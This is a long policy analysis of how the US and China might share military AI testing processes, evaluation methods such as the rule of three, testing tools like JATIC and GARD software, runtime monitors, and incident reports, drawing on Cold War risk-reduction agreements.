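An army can publish a good process and ignore it as soon as it is losing a war. There are already signs that practice differs from published guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four projects said the requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The findings show that officials can treat official guidance as optional, but not that anybody violated Directive 3000.09, since the principles come from a 2021 memo, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had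 taken at least initial steps.

Leaders are also pressing for speed. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes Hegseth, the secretary of war, as saying on 30 September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." Two days earlier, he had signed the memo on counter-drone weapons that contains the ten-day limit. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo tells officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, and to issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, which makes refusal harder.

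Faster approval isn't necessarily less safe. The memo forbids a second safety review of the same weapon for the same use unless something material has changed, which may remove only duplicated work. It also leaves the rules for using the weapons unchanged. But a rival briefed in August would have had outdated information by October, and Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth then issued a "corrected copy" in November. A new acquisition process for autonomous weapons, emphasizing rapid testing and fielding, is to follow, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Process briefings therefore need updating at least as often as doctrine briefings.

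The best reply to the objection is that a described process, like a specific declaration of doctrine, lets the other side ask specific questions. If a drone fires across the border, a government that knows the steps in the process can ask whether and when testers checked the installed version after its last update. An answer such as "yes, on 4 March" reveals very little.

A military that shares information about its processes can still lie, and there may be no independent body to confirm what it says. In an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz note that the June memorandum makes the chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for military AI. The GAO provides a partial check because it publishes findings that embarrass the Pentagon, and Chinese officers can read them for free. Washington would have good reason to ask Beijing for something comparable,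 such as a summary of internal audits.

The two sides would also have to agree on which answers are allowed. If the only options are "completed" and "not completed", the side sharing the information doesn't have to say whether a missing step was due to a waiver, a shortcut or a mistake. After several incidents, though, repeated answers of "not completed" for the same step would reveal the shortcut anyway.

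## Evaluation methods and the unofficial dialogues about them

An evaluation method specifies how to choose the test conditions, what counts as a failure, how many trials to run, and what the result proves. If a government says only that it checked a drone's software on 4 March, readers can't tell whether the testers flew the drone five times or five thousand. The method doesn't include the testers' images or scores, so two militaries can use the same one without seeing anything of each other's weapons.

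### What a method contains

Suppose the testers want to vary the light, the weather, the ground and the drone's height, with three settings for each. Trying every combination would take 81 flights. Nine well-chosen flights can cover every pair of settings, such as fog over snowy ground, but they may miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together.

The testers should also count false alarms and missed tanks separately, because a drone that never marks anything as a tank will never mistake a tractor for one but will miss every tank. They must also define what counts as a trial, because 100 correct answers on pictures of the same tractor in the same light are hardly better evidence than one.

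Deception needs a different kind of test, because an enemy doesn't choose conditions at random. One method is to give a team of attackers a budget, a deadline and a fixed amount of knowledge about the drone, then record how long they take to fool it. This measures the effort required, such as four days' work for two people with netting and paint, rather than a failure rate.

To check a simulation, testers can fly 50 real drone missions, run the same 50 on a computer, and compare the results mission by mission. Comparing only the totals can hide errors in the simulation. For example, the totals would match if the simulated drone failed five times in fog and the real one failed five times over snow.

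Finally, testers have to measure the operator and the program together. They can plant known mistakes among the boxes on the screen and count how many the operator catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program is wrong in 5% of cases and the operator catches 80% of its mistakes, so mistakes get through in 1% of cases. Engineers then improve the program until it is wrong in only 2% of cases. The operator now rarely sees a mistake, relaxes, and catches only 40% of them, so mistakes get through in 1.2% of cases. A test of the program alone would have shown a large improvement. Commanders need to hear about such results. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer 2024), a summary of a panel held in Seoul, says that how testers communicate them is key to decisions about using a system.

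### The rule of three

The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for judging what a run of trials without any failures can prove.

Suppose each flight has the same unknown probability p of failure, and the flights are independent. One flight is clean with probability 1 − p, so n flights are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The rule finds the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

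(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 clean flights it is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. (The exact figure is 0.0998%, so the shortcut costs almost nothing.)

| True failure rate | Chance of 3,000 clean flights |
|---|---|
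| 0.2% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.05% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 74% |

This test screens out almost all bad drones, but also many good ones. A drone that fails once in 2,000 flights is twice as reliable as the standard requires, yet has only a 22% chance of passing without a failure. Testers can allow for this by accepting one failure and flying more. With one failure, the bound is about 4.7/n, so roughly 4,750 flights support the same claim.

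The 95% means that a drone with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass the test at most one time in twenty. How confident anyone should be about a particular drone also depends on what they knew about it before the test. And the engineers can't keep repeating the test until they get a clean run. If they restarted after every failed run without changing the drone, and reported only the clean one, a drone with a 0.1% failure rate would have about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

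Even if a reported failure rate of 0.1% per flight is honest, it may be too high, because a fleet that makes 2,000 flights a day would average two failures a day.

### Why a changing battlefield breaks the rule

The rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same, that the trials are independent and resemble actual use, and that testers notice every failure. War can violate all of these assumptions.

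If 2,900 of the 3,000 flights took place over summer grass and 100 over snow, only those 100 flights are evidence for snow, and the bound there is about 3%. An army that moves north in December can't rely on the 0.1% bound calculated from all 3,000 flights.

Independence can fail without anyone noticing. If the testers made all 3,000 flights over 30 days, and the faults depend mostly on each day's weather, they have closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

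The enemy will also look for failures. In testing, a drone may be wrong about one vehicle in a thousand because an unusual paint pattern confuses it. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint every vehicle that way, and then the drone will be wrong nearly every time.

Software updates also complicate the count, because a retrained program is strictly a different program and the count must restart at zero. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems (2025) warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests. Earlier flights still provide some evidence, since a retrained program usually resembles the old one, but the rule of three can't be used to calculate how much.

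The rule is no use for the rarest disasters. To show that warning software raises a false nuclear alarm on fewer than one day in a million, testers would need three million days without one, or about 8,200 years.

The rule is therefore more useful for exposing exaggerated claims than for certifying weapons. Someone who reports 60 flights without a failure hasn't shown that the failure rate is below 5%.

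### What a method gives away

The rule of three is in the public domain, so a military reveals nothing by recommending it. Leakage grows as the description becomes more specific:

| What the sharer reveals | What a rival can infer |
|---|---|
| "We use the rule of three" | Nothing useful |
| "We restart the count after every retraining" | Updates probably take a while to reach the troops |
| "We fly 3,000 trials near towns and 60 over open sea" | The sharer is probably content with a 0.1% failure rate near towns and 5% at sea |
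| "We test over wet sand, in sea spray and in glare off water" | The sharer may expect to fight on a beach, and fears these conditions |

In the third row, the rival applies the rule in reverse, dividing 3 by the number of trials. A list of test conditions reveals more, since a state will mostly pay to test the conditions it is worried about.

The evaluation methods that are safest to share are also the ones a competent rival already has. Chinese engineers already know the rule of three, for example. But agreeing on a method could still help them interpret American claims. If an American drone crosses the border and Washington says it had flown 3,000 clean trials, Beijing can judge that claim only if both sides mean the same thing by "trial" and "clean", and both restart the count after an update.

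A state could also explain how it draws up its list of conditions without sharing the list. It might say that its testers interview pilots about near misses, study weather records for every region where the drone could fly, and ask outsiders what they have forgotten. Each military would then write its own list in private. The recipient would produce a weaker list because it would lack the sharer's experience, but it might still find conditions it had never considered. For civilian AI, the brief by Guest and Williams for IAPS, a think tank, similarly counts lessons learned from putting evaluations and outside audits into practice among its lower-risk topics.

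Better testing can also improve a rival's weapons. In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Imbrie and Kania propose that the United States pursue safety and security measures with China and Russia to correct misperceptions, make policies and capabilities more transparent, and prevent unintended escalation. They write that such cooperation could reduce accidents but could also let competitors field AI-enabled weapons faster and more effectively.

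Which effect is larger depends on how much each country cares about reliability before it fields a weapon, a question Imbrie and Kania leave for later research. If a rival would field an unreliable drone anyway, better testing mainly prevents accidents. If the rival is holding the drone back because it doesn't trust the technology, better testing may get it into service. The country that shared its methods would then have helped create a new threat, along with any accidents the drone still causes. Imbrie and Kania's case for cooperation is much stronger in the first situation, and an outsider will often find it hard to tell which one applies.

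### How the experts came to discuss testing

Most of the known American-Chinese discussion of military testing methods has taken place in track-two meetings. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one such series on AI and national security since October 2019. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025, according to Brookings (2025), meeting in third countries and, during the pandemic, online. The count had reached 14 by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

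DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) gives an unusually close view of how such talks work. It draws on interviews with Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and with an anonymous former senior American official.

The former official says the Chinese side preferred to begin with broad principles. To show that these weren't enough, the participants role-played an incident in which one invented country's weapon killed another's pilot. The first country blamed its algorithm. The participants soon realised that nobody would believe this explanation in a tense situation unless the country had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency. The former official calls this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese".

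The group also worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan recalls that the two sides misunderstood each other until they wrote down their terms. Where the Americans said "system", for example, the Chinese might say something that translated as "platform". The talks then moved on to test and evaluation.

Acceptable failure rates caused the most friction. According to the former official, a Chinese participant once proposed a "75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was acceptable, he asked whether the cost was one dead American. He may have been joking, but two militaries that accept different failure rates could apply the same method correctly and still field weapons that differ enormously in reliability. By the calculation above, 11 clean trials would be enough to support a failure rate below 25%, compared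 with about 3,000 for 0.1%.

In Thailand in May 2024, the American participants hoped to finish a set of proposed T&E standards. That effort probably led to the paper that appeared in December, although the DefenseScoop article, written months earlier, does not mention a paper.

### The 22 practices of December 2024

CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the main product of these dialogues, a white paper hosted by INHR and written by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, who discussed and revised it for nearly two years. Participants in earlier meetings, some from Russia, included academics and former officials with military, diplomatic, intelligence, legal, corporate and computing backgrounds. They wanted to see whether people from rival countries could agree on how to test weapons and related systems that rely heavily on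 AI.

They agreed on 22 practices. An unsigned and undated text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, gives longer wording for the same list and may be a draft. (TEVV adds "verification and validation" to T&E.) A rough way to sort the practices is by what a state would be sharing if it told a rival how it follows each one:

| Level | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Principles and policy | 3 | Take a precautionary approach; consider a binding agreement |
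| 2. Development processes | 7 | Plan tests from the start of design; test throughout a system's life; publish parts of the process |
| 3. Evaluation methods | 10 | Test in realistic conditions; validate simulations; include the human operator; identify catastrophic errors |
| 4. Tools | 0 | None |
| 5. Failure reports and test data | 2 | Share lessons from deployment; set standards for investigating serious incidents |
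| 6. Hands-on access | 0 | None |

The list mostly stays at the lower levels, and it is vague even there. Neither version contains a failure rate, a number of trials or a specific test condition. Leaving these out probably helped the experts agree, and it means the paper reveals almost nothing sensitive. But an engineer who already tests weapons would learn little from it.

In its practice on continuous testing, the longer text recommends testing before and after deployment, before every move to a different environment, and until the system is retired. An army that tests a drone only once falls short of this. But the text allows tests after an update to be narrower and shallower than the original ones without saying by how much, so an army could fly a retrained drone five times and claim to comply. The text is firmer about weapons that keep learning in the field, warning that they may enter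 states nobody has tested. The rule of three does not work for such a weapon, because its failure rate may change from one flight to the next.

The experts recommend that test plans identify which errors could be catastrophic and how to prevent, detect and repair them, especially in strategic command and control. That seems right, because nobody can run millions of trials on nuclear warning software, so testers have to reason backwards from the disaster. A false warning might need a sensor fault, a program that misreads it, and an officer who doesn't check a second sensor. Testers can examine each of these separately. The longer text adds red teams, which would attack the assumptions behind the design. Two states could safely compare how they do this analysis, but neither should hand over the results, which would amount to a list of ways to cause a disaster.

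Public release is the easiest practice for a state to adopt alone. The longer text suggests that states publish, where national security allows, their documentation standards, their criteria for how rigorously to test safety-critical parts, and their scale for the severity of accidents. The United States already publishes some of this, including the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024 and gives procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A severity scale would reveal more than most such documents, since it could show how seriously the state takes the loss of a drone.

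The practice on learning from one another goes furthest, recommending that governments share lessons from developing and deploying military AI, including lessons about incidents. The longer version adds training programmes for technical, military, political and legal experts. It doesn't say how detailed the lessons should be. A lesson could be as general as "test in winter" or could reveal a specific weakness, such as "our drone can't see white tanks at dawn", and the level of detail determines whether sharing it is safe.

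### What track two can and cannot do

Unofficial talks are good at exposing differences in wording, as with "system" and "platform", but slower at resolving them. Xiao and colleagues mention three research reports on AI terms from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, but the two sides still had no agreed glossary in October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025).

Deniability also helps in unofficial dialogues. A retired general can suggest a failure rate or role-play a scenario in which a pilot dies, and either government can disown the conversation afterwards.

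Contacts are probably the most valuable part of the unofficial dialogues. The Americans who went to Thailand met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to report back. The former official assumes that somebody at every meeting is collecting information on the Americans, and doesn't mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence gets their message to Beijing faster. This is sensible only if the Americans say nothing they want to keep secret. The former official also says that AI probably wouldn't have been on the agenda of the Biden-Xi summit in November 2023 without track two. The claim is plausible, although participants have reason to think well of their own work. The two governments held their first official AI talks the following May.

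The experts can't bind any military or discuss classified testing in such a setting. They also can't check whether an army uses their practices. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook recommends involving testers early in development, which closely matches one of the 22 practices, but former American officials could easily have brought that idea from the Pentagon to the discussions. Agreement between public documents is weak evidence that a military has adopted a practice, and even weaker evidence of what happens on a Chinese or American test range.

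Chinese experts disagree about going further. In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian can imagine "limited and localized sharing of testing and validation practices" between the two militaries someday. Sun Chenghao would rather build on agreed principles than hurry into military dialogue or technical cooperation. On the American side, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had already proposed a government dialogue on military uses of AI, building on the Biden-Xi statement about nuclear weapons.

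### The official exchange on testing advanced models

Treasury Secretary Bessent expects an official exchange on a different subject. In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026, he spoke of testing "advanced models before their release". The Straits Times reports that he added a second subject, keeping human judgement "firmly in command of this technology".

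There is no public sign that the testing exchange covers military systems. Bessent's wording fits companies releasing AI models much better than armies fielding weapons. The history of the talks also suggests a focus on commercial AI. In May he had described a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. He seemed to have in mind spreading American practices more than exchanging them, saying that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the protocol and "roll those out to the world".

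The choice of officials is another clue to what the talks can cover. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the September talks took place during consultations on the economy and trade. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired them, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report that gives 27 November as the date of the next round and says the two sides were preparing it through the same trade channel. A finance minister can arrange an exchange between AI companies or civilian institutes but can't easily promise an air force's testing methods, which is one reason the 1994 nuclear agreement had both defence ministries on its committee.

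The phrase about human judgement could apply to military systems, and Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding ten days later explicitly included them. But that understanding covers who takes part in decisions, not how anyone tests the software. Neither government has explained how it would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

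A civilian exchange could still make some military systems safer. If an army builds its staff assistant on a commercial language model, better tests before release may catch false statements or vulnerabilities to planted instructions that would otherwise reach headquarters. Those tests would help much less with the drone, because its failures depend on snow, paint and tired operators, and a company testing a general-purpose model has no reason to look for such failures.

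## Testing tools and safety software

Engineers who receive a test protocol that calls for flights over snow in fog still have to gather the pictures, run the recognition program on each one, compare the boxes it draws with the right answers and count the mistakes. A testing tool is software that does some of this work. An army that receives one might start testing within days instead of months, and will probably test more often because each test costs less.

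Programmers who turn a testing method into software have to settle many details that the method left open, such as how far a detection box may be from the tank and still count as a hit. They tend to choose what suits their own weapon and then forget that they did. For example, a default image size of 640 by 512 pixels is common in thermal cameras, so it would suggest that the drone being tested carries one. A security officer checking the manual for secrets could easily overlook this. The recipient can also run the tool on any model, including one for a new missile.

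### What the Pentagon has already published

The United States has put a good deal of this software online. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a public collection from GARD, a programme to defend AI against deliberate deception (DARPA 2021). DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists the collection's contents, including a test platform called Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an IBM library that GARD improved.

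Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, explained the decision to publish its tools in a 2023 podcast interview, the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*. He was worried about civilian systems as well as military ones, because an adversary who could make self-driving cars crash could tie up a whole city. Tools that are "open to everyone" are also open to Chinese engineers, though he wasn't trying to make Chinese weapons safer.

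DARPA planned to stop funding GARD in 2024. By that March, DARPA had passed some of its GARD tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The CDAO runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of software for testing AI models. JATIC is still active. CDAO's *Analytic Tools* listed it as a current programme in July 2026, and one of its tools, DataEval, had a new release in November.

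Armory and DataEval both carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. The Pentagon therefore can't limit who reads this code or what they use it for, whereas the 1994 nuclear agreement set such limits for sensitive papers.

The JATIC project did hold some things back. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a set of slides, lists 11 JATIC tools, five of them already open source. To use the project's own server, people needed an email address from the military, the government or certain government-linked research centres. Some of the other tools came out later, and secrecy was not always the reason for the delay. Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy* explains that the company, which develops Armory, kept its JATIC version on the closed server in 2023 because the CDAO hadn't yet decided how to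 handle open source. The company's proposal for publishing that version kept internal planning notes off the public site.

The Pentagon can publish a tool without releasing the most sensitive material, the pictures and models, because users supply their own.

### Data-quality checkers

DataEval examines the pictures rather than the recognition program. It looks for blurred or damaged files, wrong labels, near-duplicates and conditions that the collection barely covers. For the drone, it might show that only 2% of the training pictures contain snow, or that somebody labelled a few tractors as tanks.

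Checking the pictures improves safety with little effort, because engineers can fix them before anyone flies. But the checker can compare weather or camera angles only if someone recorded them with each picture. According to DataEval's guide for testers, the tool also doesn't measure how well a model withstands bad weather or deception.

The tool's code reveals very little, because its statistics are general and work equally well on non-military images, such as pictures of frogs. Whoever runs the tool keeps the results, which would reveal much more.

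A checker improves performance. One DataEval function predicts how much better a model would get with more data, and where the improvement would level off. An army could use it to decide how many more tank pictures to buy. The tool would help an attacker mainly by finding gaps in pictures stolen from the other side.

### Test harnesses

A test harness runs a model through many conditions and records how it does in each. JATIC's Natural Robustness Toolkit alters ordinary pictures to imitate difficult conditions or a different camera. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* describes a harness that combines this toolkit with DataEval. OpenTeams' *Workflows* describes a dashboard where testers with little programming experience can choose and configure these tools. Another JATIC tool turns the results into PowerPoint slides.

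Testing 1,000 pictures under each of the 81 combinations of light, weather, ground and height from the previous section means running the model on 81,000 pictures. A computer could do that overnight, while 81 flights might take weeks. The largest safety gain comes after retraining, because an army that used to test its drone once could now retest it after every update. Altered pictures only approximate real snow, though, so some real flights are still necessary.

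The test harness is usually safe to share, but its settings may not be. To imitate a particular camera, testers have to describe its lens and sensor, and a settings file left in the package would give the rival that description. The choice of weather conditions may also be revealing, but a rival could easily read too much into it. For example, MetroStar's *Integrating AI Into Government Agencies*, a page from a JATIC contractor, gives rain and snow as examples of environmental effects and doesn't mention sand, but that doesn't mean American drones never fly over deserts.

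A test harness also improves the weapon, because engineers retrain the model on whatever it got wrong. The CDAO slides recommend using test results to decide which data to collect and how to develop the model. The harness would help an attacker only if he had a copy of the sharer's model to run in it.

### Robustness libraries

A robustness library generates deceptive inputs so that engineers can see how easily an opponent could fool their model. Most of these libraries also include defences. GARD made the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for developers, who need defences to build into their models, and Armory for testers, who may be evaluating a system their army bought from someone else.

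The published code reveals little about American weapons, because universities developed most of the algorithms. HEART, another JATIC tool, reveals more because it is a smaller set of methods from the toolbox, adapted to the Pentagon's uses. Comparing the two shows which kinds of deception the selectors considered essential. The Pentagon evidently thought this disclosure acceptable, since HEART is also public.

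A test harness probably prevents more accidents between rivals than an adversarial robustness library does, because ordinary conditions such as snow and low sun confuse drones more often than deliberate deception does. The library would help if a third party tried to provoke a war by tricking one side's drone into firing.

The military effect is larger. Draper says a system usually loses a little accuracy when it becomes more robust, so the rival's drone might do slightly worse on an ordinary day. But in a war, the sharer's decoys would be less likely to fool it. The rival could also use the library's deceptive inputs to look for weaknesses in models like the sharer's. A robustness library is therefore the worst of the four kinds to give a rival privately. The case for publishing one is better, because civilian developers get the defences too. Draper expects no defence to last forever, and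 hopes a large community using the same tools will respond quickly to each new attack.

### Monitors

A monitor checks during the flight whether the drone is still inside its operating envelope. If it isn't, the monitor hands control back to the operator, or aborts the attack if the radio link is down. DataEval can do the checking, by detecting when new pictures differ statistically from the training pictures. The response depends on the weapon and its operator.

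It is hard to decide how large a difference should set off the alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 flights leave the envelope. The monitor detects 18 of them but also gives false alarms on 49 (5%) of the other 980 flights. Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) are real, so operators may start to ignore its alarms. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will miss more real cases. They need records from their own flights to find a good setting.

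A monitor is especially valuable against accidental war because it can work even in conditions that testers overlooked. Its code for comparing pictures reveals almost nothing, but the alarm setting and the statistics of the training pictures should stay private. They describe the drones' operating envelope, and an enemy who had them could try to set off the alarm on purpose and send the drones home.

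A monitor doesn't make the drone any better at recognising tanks. It may still lead to risk compensation if commanders expect it to catch any problem and start sending drones into doubtful weather. For civilian AI, Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could jointly evaluate monitoring systems without the same risks as evaluating the models themselves. That seems a reasonable place for militaries to start too, provided each side tests its own monitor on its own data.

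### Four ways to hand over a tool

The sharer also has to choose a form for the tool:

| Form | What the recipient still has to do | What the sharer gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Write the whole tool | Only what the text mentions |
| Small reference program | Write the full tool, using the example as a guide | A few coding choices |
| Readable source code | Adapt it to its own models | Default settings, comments and forgotten test files |
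| Finished program that nobody can inspect | Nothing, if it happens to fit | Less than source code, but engineers can infer a lot by running it |

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* describes MAITE, a specification for how five components of a test should fit together: the dataset, the loader that feeds it in batches, the program that alters pictures, the model, and the measure of success. Anyone can write a component that follows the specification, and it should work with everyone else's.

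An automatic check can confirm that a component has the right form, but not that its numbers mean the right thing. In this scheme, for instance, four numbers define a box around a tank by giving two opposite corners. A programmer who takes them to be the centre, width and height would still use four numbers, so the component could pass the check and produce worthless scores.

A small reference program would expose this mistake. Both sides could run their own tools and the reference program on the same public pictures and compare the answers. In a suitable example from DataEval's introduction, a few lines of code find three pairs of near-duplicates in a well-known set of small photographs. If a rival's checker finds different pairs, its programmers know to investigate.

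Armies need time to write their own tools, and some will never finish. Even inside the American programme, developers had to try two ways of fitting their tool to MAITE, according to XAITK's *JATIC*. The tool shows which parts of a picture influenced a model. A foreign army without access to those developers would probably find the fitting harder.

The formula from the second section shows when this loss is worth accepting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sharing the source code has a safety value of 30 units and a leakage of 27, for a net gain of 3. With only a specification, the rival is half as likely to get a working tool and gets it a year later, so it benefits for four years instead of five. The safety value falls to 30 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12. If leakage falls to 3, because the rival sees no default settings or test files, the net gain rises to 9. But if the rival has so few programmers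 that the safety value falls to 2, sharing the specification does slightly more harm than good. Risk compensation would lower all these results.

A rival may also suspect that the sharer has tampered with the software. It can't rule this out if it receives a finished program, and can do so only with effort if it receives source code. If it receives a specification, it runs only code it wrote itself.

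Separate tools are also less likely to contain the same mistakes. If both armies use one harness that counts some misses as hits, both will trust their drones too much. If each writes its own, comparing the two on public pictures may reveal the error. Bucknall and colleagues point to a precedent in cryptography, where countries agreed on international standards while keeping their own secure implementations.

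For most military tools, sharing a specification with a small reference program seems best. Sharing source code makes sense for general tools such as data checkers, particularly those already online. A finished program is hard to recommend because the recipient can neither trust it fully nor adapt it to its own weapon.

### What a download leaves out

Chinese engineers can download DataEval for free, so there is little point in the two governments negotiating over the code itself. Handing over a public program leaks nothing new, but it doesn't add much either.

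A military that downloads the software still has work to do, however. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said at a think-tank event covered by DefenseScoop that the CDAO could customise the GARD tools for the Pentagon's needs, which implies that the public versions didn't meet all of them. The CDAO's slides list three problems in testing military AI: testers lack experience and specialist knowledge, tools are hard to spread across different missions, and few tools reproduce realistic conditions. The government that paid for the software had these problems, so a rival with the same software may well have them too.

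Someone has to decide which weather matters for a particular drone, when its monitor should sound the alarm, and what to do when two tests give conflicting results. These decisions require tacit knowledge, which is hard to share and also limited what American engineers could share about complex nuclear locks. The slides include a little of this knowledge. According to them, testers will almost certainly get the split between training and test data wrong the first time, so they should save some data for later, and their first measures of success won't be the right ones.

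Helping a rival adapt a tool to its weapon would give away far more than sharing the tool itself, because the advice, like advice on those locks, would reveal something about the helper's own weapons. It would also improve the rival's weapon. It would be safer for engineers from both sides to adapt a public tool to a cheap commercial drone that neither army uses. They could work through the choices together, including the mistakes, and then each side could adapt the tool to its own drones in private.

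## Failure and incident reports

Engineers from two rival armies can talk freely about everything that goes wrong when they adapt a public tool to a cheap commercial drone. They would learn more from the failures of weapons already in service, but those failures are much harder to discuss.

A message about such a failure can be an incident notice or a failure report. An incident notice, sent within minutes or hours, keeps an accident from being read as an attack. It needs hardly any technical content because it goes to a duty officer who has to decide whether to shoot back. A failure report follows weeks or months later and helps others avoid the same fault. It goes to an engineer, who can do little without technical content. In the weighing model, a notice reduces the harm an accident does, and a report reduces the chance of another.

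### How Washington and Moscow handled notices

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. It requires each to notify the other in three situations:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might detonate one of its nuclear weapons;
- its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or something seems to be interfering with them;
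- it plans to launch a missile beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

The first two apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and each government judges that for itself. After an accident, the weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline. The two governments agreed to consult about how the agreement was working, and from 1972 a standing commission gave them a private place to do so.

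The word "unexplained" means that a government doesn't have to know what went wrong before it sends a notice. This matters because an investigation can take months.

Advance notice of missile launches became routine, but there is no well-known case of an accident notice. The United States could have sent one in November 1979, when test data got into its live warning system and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The false alarm arguably met the second condition. Moscow seems to have learned of it from the press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Carter a worried message.

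Governments have used the hotline in more situations than the agreement lists as triggers. Washington used it to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, according to War on the Rocks. In 1987 the two governments agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. None of these situations was a nuclear accident, so a channel may be useful for purposes its designers didn't list.

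The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with more frequent incidents, in which American and Soviet crews aimed guns at each other's ships and flew low over them. The agreement forbade simulated attacks, required ships to signal their manoeuvres, and called for warnings three to five days before dangerous exercises. After an incident, the navies exchanged information through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Officers from both navies met once a year to review that year's incidents.

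American naval officers generally credit the agreement with making dangerous encounters rarer, although the political thaw of the early 1970s probably helped. The reviews continued even after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. But the agreement covered only the high seas, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

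An annual review would suit military AI well. After a drone incident, one side knows what its software did and the other knows what its radar detected. Officers can compare the two accounts a few months later and agree on what a better notice would have contained.

### The US-China incident channel

In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An agreement on an incident channel followed in September. The Chinese text, as reproduced in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has one sentence on the channel, in which the two countries agree to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet uses nearly the same words, with "SI" instead of "AI".

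Neither text defines an incident. It was also unclear what each side would tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The 2026 sentence has none of the 1971 agreement's specific terms, which included three triggers for notification, a named communication line and a duty to deal with the weapon.

Experts have suggested quite different definitions. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an incident would be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. VOA collected three more proposals:

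| Expert | What the channel might cover |
|---|---|
| Paul Triolo, DGA-Albright Stonebridge | An AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources without authorisation |
| Kyle Chan, Brookings | Serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital |
| Melanie Sisson, Brookings | Accidents during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI |

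Sisson adds that both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems. Nobody on this list mentions a drone that fires across a border, and it's unclear whether the channel would cover one.

Under all these definitions, someone has to decide whether AI caused the event or was at least involved in it. For a military notice, it would be better to define an incident by what the other side can see. A government could promise to notify the other side whenever one of its uncrewed or automated weapons, without an order, crosses the border, fires, or locks its targeting radar onto the other side's forces. The duty officer could then send the notice at once and leave engineers to determine the cause.

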